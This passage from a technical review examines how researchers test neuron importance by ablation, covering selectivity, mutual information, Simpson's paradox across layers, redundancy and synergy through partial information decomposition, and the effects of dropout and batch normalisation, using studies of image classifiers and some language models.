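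This may help explain why many of the low-entropy neurons in the study responded to several features. One in the sixteenth block preferred circles, squares and the colour pink. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues interpret such neurons as evidence of superposition. They also found that pairs of features that shared low-entropy neurons more strongly tended to be closer together in CLIP's output and easier to confuse, though the correlation was weak.

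They caution against dismissing high-entropy neurons, because the neurons' preferred features may be missing from the images. For example, a neuron that responded only to dogs would show no clear preference among coloured shapes.

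## Removing one neuron at a time to test its importance

Researchers test a neuron's importance by removing neurons one at a time and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Removing a selective neuron usually has almost no effect on overall accuracy, but it can greatly change accuracy on one class, and researchers have disagreed about which result matters more.

### The procedure and its choices

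The experimenter measures the trained network's performance on held-out inputs, removes one neuron, measures again and restores the neuron. Repeating this for every neuron ranks them by how much performance drops when each is removed. The experimenter can then compare this ranking with one based on entropy, selectivity or classification accuracy. A layer of 4,096 neurons requires 4,096 passes through the test set.

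Neurons A and E from the earlier sections show why it matters whether a neuron is fixed at zero or at its mean activation. Fixing A at zero changes its activation for only 10% of inputs. Fixing E, which outputs 2 for class 1 and 1 otherwise, at zero changes its activation for every input, and some of the damage could come from removing a constant 1 that was present when the later layers were trained. Fixing each neuron at its mean (0.1 for A and 1.1 for E) shifts both activations by the same amounts, which makes the comparison fairer.

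However, the mean can also be an unusual value. Neuron A never outputs its mean of 0.1, but it outputs zero for most inputs. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found the mean more damaging than zero in their CIFAR-10 networks, even though they computed a separate mean for each position in a feature map. Amjad and colleagues, who worked with fully connected networks, sometimes found the mean slightly less damaging. Both groups used zero in their main experiments.

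Some researchers set the neuron's incoming weights and bias to zero instead. In a plain ReLU layer, this also makes the activation zero. But if batch normalisation comes between the weighted sum and the ReLU, it adds its own constant, so the "removed" neuron may output a fixed positive number. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) also uses milder interventions, which change a value by a fixed amount or proportion instead of removing it.

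The damage from removing a neuron can be measured by the change in accuracy, in loss, or in the network's raw score for the correct class. Accuracy changes only when the network's answer changes from right to wrong or the reverse. Loss, the quantity that training minimises, also reflects how confident the network is. If the probability it gives the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that image rises from 0.15 to 0.74 bits, but the answer is still right. Loss is therefore better for detecting the small effects of single removals. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) uses the drop in raw score for convolutional networks but switches to accuracy for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Transformers rescale their activations with layer normalisation, which can hide a difference in raw scores even when the final decision changes.

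The experimenter can average the damage from removing a neuron over all classes or measure it for each class separately. Much of the disagreement about selective neurons comes from this choice.

### Selectivity and overall damage

DeepMind (2018) noted in its summary of work by Morcos and colleagues that selective neurons are easier to interpret. The researchers tested whether these neurons are also more important.

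They used three networks: a fully connected network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections that skip layers) for ImageNet. They removed one neuron at a time and used Spearman's correlation to compare each neuron's class selectivity index with the effect of its removal on test loss. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

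On MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the impact of removing it was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective neurons had minimal impact. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

These figures combine neurons from different layers. In all three networks, removing neurons from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones, and in the two convolutional networks, selectivity also rose with depth. Together, these trends could produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later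 layers showed none.

Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information. It too predicted damage poorly, although the two seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

Their results with batch normalisation supported the same conclusion. Batch normalisation lowered the selectivity of feature maps and raised their mutual information, and networks trained with it kept more of their accuracy as neurons were removed. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network. But batch normalisation changes much else about training, so this comparison cannot establish that lower selectivity made the networks more robust. Experiments that change selectivity directly, covered in a later section, are a better test.

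Arithmetic also suggests that removing a selective neuron should do little overall damage. A perfect detector of one class is already at zero for all other images, so fixing it at zero can only affect images of its own class. Even if the network then got every image of that class wrong, accuracy would fall by at most 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 0.1 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

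### Damage to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied to Morcos and colleagues by measuring how much accuracy each class lost when a neuron was removed. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

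The two results are consistent because every class has 200 test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A fall of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and a fall of 15 points lowers it by 0.04. Together, the two classes account for roughly half of the overall fall of 0.2 points. The network recognised 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms, out of 73,000 photographs.

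Other neurons showed the same pattern as the bed neuron. In the three convolutional layers of this network that Zhou and colleagues plotted, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. In the last of these layers, however, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class, and the largest drop for a class was 50 points.

The worst-hit of 365 classes will show some damage by chance, but a control experiment suggests that chance is not the main explanation. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's activations, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated the activations back, which removes a random mixture of neurons instead of a single neuron. Accuracy on the worst-hit class fell less than when they removed single neurons. The damage is therefore partly due to individual neurons specialising in particular classes.

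They also removed several neurons for each class, at each step choosing the one whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Removing the top five lowered the class's accuracy by 28% on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for properties that predict how much accuracy falls when a neuron is removed. They plot a fall in accuracy as a negative number, so the positive correlation they found between selectivity and the change in overall accuracy means that removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues. For the worst-hit class, the correlation was negative, so removing more selective neurons tended to do more damage. The weight norm, the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights, was the only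 property they tested for which higher values went with more damage on both measures.

Researchers disagree about how well selectivity predicts damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues describe the correlation as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Morcos study, give it as about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. A correlation of that size explains only about 5% of the variation in the rankings. Barrett and colleagues add that some highly selective neurons were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant.

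Selectivity was more useful for predicting which class would suffer most when a neuron was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction on the neurons of three networks, then tested it on two others. Given each neuron's selectivity for all 365 classes, the classifier was right for 38.1% of neurons, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Some of this success could come from a few classes that are easy to damage. Given each neuron's overlap with labelled visual concepts instead, the classifier was right for 38.7%, a difference of only three of the 512 neurons tested (256 in one layer of each network).

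### When removing a neuron helps

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found that removing selective neurons can improve performance. They studied AlexNet and VGG-19 (a deeper relative of VGG-16), removing each of the 4,096 neurons in the layers fc6 and fc7 one at a time. They tested the networks on the five images of each ImageNet class that the networks classified best, 5,000 images in total.

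Removing one neuron had a tiny effect on AlexNet's loss, with a median change of +0.05% in fc6 and +0.06% in fc7. Removing one fc6 neuron with a selectivity index of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.05%, while removing another with an index of 0.71 raised it by 0.29%. The table compares this study's correlations between selectivity and damage with those from the other studies. A positive number means that removing more selective neurons did more damage, so the last figure has the opposite sign to the one Barrett and colleagues give.

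| Study | Neurons removed | Measure of damage | Correlation with selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | MNIST network | Loss | 0.095 |
| Morcos and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network | Loss | −0.428 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc6 | Loss | −0.43 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc7 | Loss | −0.09 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc6 | Loss | −0.32 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc7 | Loss | −0.10 |
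| Zhou and colleagues | AlexNet trained on Places | Accuracy for the worst-hit class | about 0.22 |

To see why removing a neuron might help, Kanda and colleagues examined 597 neurons in AlexNet's fc6 that had above-median selectivity and whose removal lowered the total loss. Removing them typically raised the loss for the neuron's preferred class but lowered it for the other classes. One likely reason for the fall is that these neurons sometimes respond to images of other classes and push the network towards the wrong answer. The median rise for the preferred class was only about 1.4 times the median fall for the others, so the falls across the 999 other classes together outweighed it.

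The negative correlations may reflect how rarely a neuron is active more than its preference for a class. With only five images per class, a neuron that switches on at random for 5% of images will usually be on for three of the five images in at least one class. This gives it an index of about 0.85, even though it has no preference. Kanda and colleagues also measured sparseness, which ignores the classes and is high when a few images produce most of a neuron's activation. In fc6, sparseness had a stronger negative correlation with damage than selectivity did, at −0.51 in AlexNet and −0.41 in VGG-19.

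Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, separated the effects of selectivity and activity by removing small groups of neurons from four ImageNet networks. For each class and layer, they sorted the neurons into 16 equal groups by how much more they responded to that class than to others and by how active they were in general. They then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

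Removing the group of neurons that was both the most selective and the most active did the most damage in all four networks. In one AlexNet layer, removing it lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for images of bookcases. In AlexNet and VGG-16, removing other groups, including equally selective but less active ones, rarely made much difference. The class selectivity index cannot identify the most damaging group to remove because it does not measure the size of a neuron's response.

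Hayne and colleagues also found that neurons that responded less to a class than to other classes carried plenty of information about it, but that removing them did not affect how well the network identified that class. However, they removed neurons by setting them to zero and measured the effect on images of that class. Many of these neurons were probably already close to zero on those images, so the test could hardly have detected whether the network used them. Fixing them at their mean activation would be a better test.

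### Neurons selective for features

Neurons can also be selective for features shared by many classes. Ukita (2018) measured how strongly neurons in image classifiers preferred edges at one orientation, as Hubel and Wiesel had done with cells in cats. According to Leavitt and Morcos, removing highly orientation-selective neurons lowered accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues say this was true of the early layers, and that removing neurons from deeper layers had little overall effect. One would expect this if many classes depend on edges.

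Which features matter also depends on how the network was trained. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compares a standard image classifier with one whose training imitates the development of human vision. The researchers removed groups of first-layer neurons with low or high sensitivity to colour, and groups tuned to coarse or fine detail. The developmental network depended more than the standard one on neurons with low colour sensitivity and on those tuned to coarse detail.

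Bau and colleagues (2020) linked neurons that detect particular features to particular classes. They removed the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier one at a time and measured the network's balanced accuracy at telling one class from all the others, where guessing would score 50%. For ski resorts, the four most important neurons detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

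| Neurons removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern held for other classes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for each class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training images and measured accuracy on separate images, so choosing the neurons whose removal did the most damage did not inflate these results.

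They also found that the neurons that best matched a visual concept tended to be important for many classes. A snow neuron, for example, could help the network recognise several kinds of winter scene, so its class selectivity index might be only modest even though the network relies on it to recognise ski resorts.

### Later training stages and newer models

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tested a 50-layer residual network at different points during its training on ImageNet, whereas the studies above tested networks that had finished training. They removed more and more neurons in order of selectivity. In the early and middle layers, removing selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones at every stage of training. The damage from removing selective neurons was greatest in the first few epochs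 (passes through the training data), although this was less clear in one of the three blocks of layers. In the last block, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

Recent work on vision transformers and other large models mostly removes groups of neurons. *Granular Concept Circuits* traces sets of connected neurons that represent a concept. Removing these sets from a vision transformer lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random neurons. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) starts by estimating how much single neurons contribute to a prediction. But it argues that neurons should be assessed jointly along paths through the network, because later layers build on the features that earlier ones detect.

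*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studies models that take images and text. It ranks neurons by a combination of how active they are and how much a small change in their activation would affect the loss, then finds how many of the top neurons it must remove before the model collapses. Its main result is that removing a small share of the neurons is enough to cause collapse.

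Similar tests work beyond standard image classification. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) used a form of category entropy to find class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model. In one test it silenced 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, and it concluded that class-specific neurons affect classification more than randomly chosen ones. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* silenced groups of face-selective neurons in an image network. The more strongly the neurons responded, the more recognition suffered, with a correlation of about 0.6 in magnitude. Silencing only the face-selective neurons in the first five layers also weakened the sixth layer's response to faces, so the sixth layer evidently depends on the earlier ones.

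Most of these studies remove random neurons as a control, which shows that the damage does not come merely from the number of neurons removed. But the results of Hayne and colleagues suggest that removing very active neurons may do more damage regardless of which feature they represent. A stronger control would use random neurons from the same layers with similar average activity.

### Why a small effect is hard to interpret

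If accuracy falls sharply both when a neuron's activation is replaced with zero and when it is replaced with its mean, the network very probably needs that neuron. A small effect is much more ambiguous, because the neuron may be irrelevant or, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, redundant with others.

Some training methods encourage this redundancy. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and Morcos and colleagues note that a network can compensate by copying information to several neurons. If half the neurons drop out at each step, information copied to four neurons is missing only one time in 16, rather than half the time. When Zhou and colleagues added this much dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing single neurons from that layer reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class far less. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower than without dropout, so the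 layer still worked, but the information about each class was spread over more neurons.

Removing neurons in pairs can reveal some of what single removals miss. One can compare the damage from removing both neurons with the sum of the damage from removing each alone:

interaction = damage(both) − damage(first) − damage(second)

The two redundant neurons in the first section both detected sevens, so removing either one doesn't change accuracy. If a tenth of the images are sevens, removing both lowers accuracy by 10 points, so the interaction is +10. In the synergistic pair, the class depends on whether exactly one neuron is on, so removing either neuron lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Removing both also gives 50%, so the interaction is −50. Single removals therefore miss the redundant pair but detect the synergistic one, while mutual information computed for one neuron at a time does the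 opposite.

Redundancy of this kind occurs in trained networks. Amjad and colleagues report that when Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of neurons from an MNIST network, the damage was often greater than the combined damage from removing each neuron alone. But a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, and testing them all would still miss information shared by three or more neurons.

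## Removing neurons in groups, layer by layer

In cumulative ablation, researchers test one sequence of growing groups of neurons rather than every possible group. They order the neurons, remove the first few, measure accuracy, then remove a few more without restoring the earlier ones, and continue until none are left. Plotting accuracy against the number of neurons removed gives an ablation curve.

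To test a score, researchers plot accuracy as they remove neurons from lowest score to highest, then again from highest to lowest. They compare both curves with the average curve over several random orders. If the score reflects importance, accuracy should fall later than under random removal when the low-scoring neurons go first, and sooner when the high-scoring ones do.

The value that replaces each activation can have a large effect, because the distortion adds up as more neurons are removed. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) removed random neurons from two language models, OPT 1.3b and Mistral 7b, in steps of 10%. Fixing each neuron at its most common activation did the least damage, and using the mean or zero did only slightly more. Randomly resampling activations did by far the most damage. Curves are therefore comparable only if they use the same replacement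 method.

### Networks that memorise are more fragile

Even removing neurons in random order can reveal differences between networks. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network that memorises its training examples needs more of its capacity than one that finds a general rule, so a neuron removed at random is more likely to be one it needs. To force networks to memorise, they shuffled the labels of some or all of the training images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then removed neurons in ten random orders, from every hidden layer of the MNIST network and from the last three layers of the other two.

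They measured accuracy on the training images, because nothing can predict a shuffled label for a new image. All the networks started near 100%. Those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster, although the curves did not always match the fraction of labels shuffled exactly.

Removing neurons tests only changes that line up with individual neurons, so Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all the neurons at once, scaled to each neuron's normal variance. The memorising networks were again more sensitive. They are therefore vulnerable to disturbed activations in general, not only to the loss of particular neurons.

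The same pattern appeared in networks trained on unshuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, varying only the initial weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best kept their accuracy longer under ablation than the five that generalised worst. The networks seemed to fall into separate clusters instead of varying smoothly. The researchers suggest this may be because training found only a few kinds of solution.

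They then asked whether fragility could replace a test set. They trained another 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, and summarised each ablation curve by the area under it. This area correlated with test accuracy at 0.914. When they drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, their pick was among the best five 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice. On average, it was one percentage point less accurate than the best of the 48. Part of the high correlation may come from separating good settings from plainly bad ones, which is easier than ranking the good ones.

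Dropout complicates such comparisons because a flat start to the curve may reflect only the dropout used in training. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of neurons removed reached the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others.

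### Why ranking the whole network misleads

Removing neurons in random order shows which networks are fragile, but not which neurons matter. To study the importance of individual neurons, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) expanded their earlier study to five designs of fully connected network in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*.

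| Data | Neurons in each hidden layer | Networks per setting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100, 100 | 50 |
| FashionMNIST | 100, 100 | 50 |
| FashionMNIST, small | 20, 20 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250, 500, 250, 500 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, funnel | 1,000, 750, 500, 250 | 35 |

They trained ReLU and sigmoid versions of each design in four ways: with no extra measures, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, or dropout plus batch normalisation. They ranked the neurons by activation entropy, mutual information and KL selectivity, using two bins.

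The first rankings combined neurons from both hidden layers of each MNIST and FashionMNIST network. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST with weight decay, removing the 101 neurons with the lowest entropy left almost the same accuracy as removing 101 at random. With dropout, it left accuracy 51 percentage points lower than random removal did. Taken at face value, the dropout result means that the neurons whose activations vary least are the most important.

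This happened because scores were generally higher in the second layer. In the dropout networks, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information with the label than any second-layer neuron, and entropy showed a similar gap. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons first therefore removed almost all of the first layer before any of the second. Once all 100 first-layer neurons are fixed at zero, no information about the image reaches the rest of the network, so it gives every image the same answer. Removing the same number of neurons at random would have left about half of each layer in place. The curve shows that the network needs its first layer, which was already clear, but it reveals little about which neurons in that layer matter.

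### Results within each layer

The scores worked much better when Amjad and colleagues ranked and removed neurons from one layer at a time. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between removing 80 of the 100 first-layer neurons by score and removing 80 at random.

| Networks | Score | Lowest removed | Highest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, dropout | Mutual information | +21.9 | −47.4 |
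| FashionMNIST, ReLU, weight decay | KL selectivity | +15.2 | −30.7 |
| MNIST, sigmoid, weight decay | Mutual information | +10 | −11 |

Both differences for the MNIST networks with ReLU have a p-value of 7.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. The test gives this value when all 50 networks differ in the same direction, so the result did not depend on a few unusual networks.

The order of removal made little difference in the second layer of the MNIST networks, where removing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons had almost no effect. The neurons there had high scores, so they were not inactive. Amjad and colleagues conclude that many were redundant.

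Mutual information was the best guide in the FashionMNIST networks, and entropy was the weakest, as one would expect of a score that ignores the labels. KL selectivity was less consistent. In the small FashionMNIST networks trained with dropout, removing first-layer neurons with low KL selectivity lowered accuracy more than random removal did, and removing those with high KL selectivity lowered it less. Amjad and colleagues infer that class-specific neurons harm a layer this small. However, the curves show only that these neurons were less useful than the others. They would show harm if removing the neurons raised accuracy above its starting level.

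The results for sigmoid networks were weak and sometimes reversed. In the MNIST networks trained with dropout, removing the 80 first-layer neurons with the lowest entropy left accuracy 42.8 points lower than random removal did. This is probably because a sigmoid neuron can have low entropy when it is always close to 1. Fixing it at zero then changes the input to the next layer for every image, even if the neuron carried no information. The sigmoid results in the table come from fixing neurons at their means, which avoids this problem.

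The rankings also lost most of their usefulness with batch normalisation. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST, removing the 80 first-layer neurons with the highest KL selectivity lowered accuracy by only 13 points, and removing the 80 with the lowest was no better than random removal. Amjad and colleagues suspect that two bins are too coarse for these networks. In the earlier version of the study, they also suggest that batch normalisation combined with dropout makes the deeper layers more redundant, so it matters less which neurons are removed.

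### Counting active and redundant neurons

The shape of the curves can also show how many neurons a layer uses. In the third layer of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with weight decay, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. The scores identified the important neurons in this layer almost perfectly, but mainly by separating active neurons from inactive ones.

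The fourth layer has 500 neurons. The 100 with the highest scores were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed before classification failed. The neurons ranked from about 101 to 250 must therefore contain much of the same information as the top 100, since otherwise removing the top 100 would have made classification fail. In the funnel networks, which have 250 neurons in this layer, the corresponding numbers were 30 and 70.

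The funnel networks also showed a weakness of the two-bin scores. More than half of the 750 neurons in the second layer had zero entropy, but removing them lowered accuracy. They were always on, like neuron E, so the threshold at zero hid any variation in their activations. Amjad and colleagues suggest that this variation may have carried information. Later layers may instead have relied on the constant part of the activation. Fixing the neurons at their means would have preserved that part.

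In the same layer, accuracy rose as the researchers removed the neurons ranked 500 to 600 by mutual information or KL selectivity. They suggest that earlier removals had left the network with conflicting information, but call this "far-fetched". Removing a group can help some classes. In the music test in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, silencing neurons selected for classical music and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop, while silencing random neurons had no effect.

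### Simpson's paradox

Amjad and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Morcos and colleagues to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. An example with four hypothetical neurons is enough to show this reversal.

| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy lost on removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
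| Q | 1 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| R | 2 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| S | 2 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Q is more informative than P, and removing it does more damage. The same is true of S compared with R. Yet the correlation between information and damage over all four neurons is −0.79, because the neurons in layer 2 are more informative on average but do less damage when removed. Pruning the two least informative neurons in the network would remove P and Q, the two whose removal does the most damage. Pruning the less informative neuron in each layer would remove P and R instead.

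In a real example, Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks that each included three hidden layers of five neurons, and removed the 150 neurons in those layers one at a time. They compared the damage with Taylor saliency, a common pruning score that multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the loss changes with it. The correlations within the three layers were 0.21, 0.20 and 0.30, but the correlation across all three layers pooled together was −0.30. The size of a neuron's outgoing weights also correlated positively with damage within every layer, but the pooled correlation was −0.40. The change of sign is clear, although most of the correlations within layers were weak and only some were statistically significant.

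### Does the paradox settle the dispute?

Simpson's paradox is a plausible explanation for the weak correlation between selectivity and damage in the MNIST network that Morcos and colleagues tested. The network's design was much like those in the Amjad study, and the correlation came from pooling both layers.

Pooling neurons across layers cannot fully explain the results for convolutional networks, because the negative relationship appeared mostly within the early layers, and pooling cannot make a correlation negative within a single layer. It remains unclear why selective neurons mattered less in those early layers but more in the first layer of many of the networks that Amjad and colleagues tested.

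Batch normalisation is one possible explanation for the negative correlation, because the convolutional networks used it. In the Amjad study, however, it mostly weakened the relationship between score and importance, which would explain a correlation near zero better than a negative one. The convolutional networks also combined it with dropout, so the effect of batch normalisation alone is unknown.

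The studies also removed neurons differently. Morcos and colleagues removed them one at a time when they tested selectivity, which underestimates the importance of neurons whose role others can fill. If selective neurons in early layers were easier to replace in this way than unselective ones, selectivity could correlate negatively with importance in single removals but positively in group removals. But group removal alone does not reverse the result, since Ranadive and colleagues also removed neurons cumulatively and still found selective neurons less important in the early and middle layers.

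The choice of score may matter more. A neuron that hardly ever activates can have the maximum selectivity index but little mutual information, and fixing it at zero changes almost nothing. In a layer with many such neurons, damage could therefore correlate negatively with the index and positively with mutual information. Mutual information did seem somewhat related to damage in the very early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, so this explanation remains possible.

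A direct test would be to train the same convolutional network design with and without batch normalisation, score its neurons with both the index and mutual information, and remove them one at a time and in groups within each layer. Until someone does this, the paradox is a good reason not to rank neurons across layers, but it does not show that selective neurons are generally important.

### Redundant and synergistic neurons

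Redundancy and synergy affect ablation curves in opposite ways. Suppose a network has to distinguish two equally common classes, and two duplicate neurons each identify the class perfectly. Each has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, so both rank at the top. Removing the highest-scoring neurons first eliminates both almost immediately, and accuracy collapses. Removing a random half of a large layer eliminates both only about a quarter of the time. Part of the damage from removing high-scoring neurons may therefore come from removing a neuron together with its duplicate.

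In the synergistic pair from the first section, the class depends on whether exactly one neuron is on, and each neuron has zero mutual information with the class. An experimenter who removes the lowest scorers first therefore starts with these two, and accuracy falls to 50%. Ranking by entropy would protect them, because each is on for half the inputs and so has the maximum entropy of 1 bit.

This could explain an odd result in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks. In networks trained with weight decay, removing neurons with low mutual information or low KL selectivity was no better than removing those with high values, and random removal was better than either. Only entropy had a positive relationship with importance. Neurons in this layer had high entropy but little individual information about the class, as in the synergistic pair. A random half of the layer contains both high and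 low scorers, so its advantage suggests that the network depends on having both together. These observations support synergy but do not prove it, because Amjad and colleagues did not measure how much information groups of neurons carried jointly.

### What partial information decomposition adds

Partial information decomposition (PID) divides the information that several neurons carry about the label into separate parts. For two neurons with activations X₁ and X₂ and label Y,

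I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives

I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant − synergistic

For the duplicates this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and for the synergistic pair it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Ordinary mutual information gives only this difference, because it provides three equations for four unknowns. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review of the proposed measures, explains that the definition of redundancy has to come from outside classical information theory.

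The amounts of redundancy and synergy can depend on how redundancy is defined. Suppose there are four equally common classes, each labelled with two bits, and each of two neurons encodes a different bit. Each neuron has 1 bit of information about the class and together they have 2, so redundancy minus synergy is zero. Intuitively, both are zero, because the neurons encode different things. But one common definition, which *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the neurons' individual amounts of information, which gives these two neurons 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

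The decomposition also becomes unwieldy as neurons are added, with 7,579 parts for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) therefore summarise it as the average number of neurons one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the label. A value of 1 means that all the information can be obtained from single neurons. In networks whose activations could take only a few values, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this average fell during training and from layer to layer. This agrees with Amjad and colleagues' finding that mutual information per neuron rose with depth.

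Gutknecht and colleagues avoid both obstacles by measuring only what the layer loses without a given neuron. They call this the neuron's vulnerability:

vᵢ = [I(layer; Y) − I(layer without neuron i; Y)] / I(layer; Y)

Vulnerability is 0 for each duplicate and 1 for each neuron in the synergistic pair, and it requires no definition of redundancy. In the ten MNIST networks, its correlation with the accuracy lost when a neuron was removed was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers, from shallowest to deepest. The pooled correlation was 0.72, so vulnerability passed the test that Taylor saliency failed.

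They also trained networks in which one random neuron in a layer was silent at each step. This cut the layer's average vulnerability about a hundredfold and left test accuracy essentially unchanged. Removing a neuron from such a layer then reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

Removing a neuron with zero vulnerability may still do harm. The other neurons still contain the information, but the later layers have fixed weights and may be unable to use it. Vulnerability also doesn't measure the effect of removing several neurons together, since two duplicates each score zero even if losing both is disastrous.

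Vulnerability also becomes uninformative in wide layers. Five neurons with eight activation levels each have 32,768 possible patterns, fewer than the 60,000 images in MNIST's training set. In a layer of hundreds of neurons, almost every image has its own pattern even after one neuron is removed, so the remaining neurons appear to determine the label and every neuron's vulnerability is close to zero. Gutknecht and colleagues found vulnerabilities of practically zero throughout an autoencoder with up to 2,048 activations per layer, probably for this reason.

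PID can also be a training goal. Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, studied networks that store patterns and recall them from damaged versions. Training each neuron to maximise the redundancy between its input from other neurons and the correct answer raised capacity from 0.14 to 1.59 patterns per neuron. This redundancy is between a neuron's inputs, so the result is not evidence that duplicate neurons are useful. Maximising ordinary mutual information with the correct answer worked about as well, at 1.62.

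In large models, researchers usually measure synergy for pairs of components and average the results. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, did this for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They recorded the strength of each head's output while several language models wrote 100-token responses. They measured how much information each pair carried over time, separating information the two heads shared from information only the pair together provided. Removing heads in order from the most synergistic to the most redundant changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads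 lowered accuracy least.

These results fit the idea that synergy is fragile, but the heads were ranked across the whole model, and the most synergistic ones were concentrated in the middle layers. Random heads come from every layer, so removing the synergistic heads could do more damage because the middle layers are important, rather than because the heads are synergistic. Comparing the removal of synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help distinguish these explanations.

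## How changing selectivity in training affects accuracy and robustness

To find out whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, researchers have to train networks with more or less selectivity and compare the results. Ablation cannot show this because it tests only networks that learned with selective neurons in place.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* notes that dropout, batch normalisation and training without labels reduce selectivity without reducing performance. These techniques also change much else about a network, so Leavitt and Morcos made selectivity itself part of the training objective.

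### Adding selectivity to the loss

Leavitt and Morcos added a second term to the usual loss for classifiers, which is called cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy − α × S

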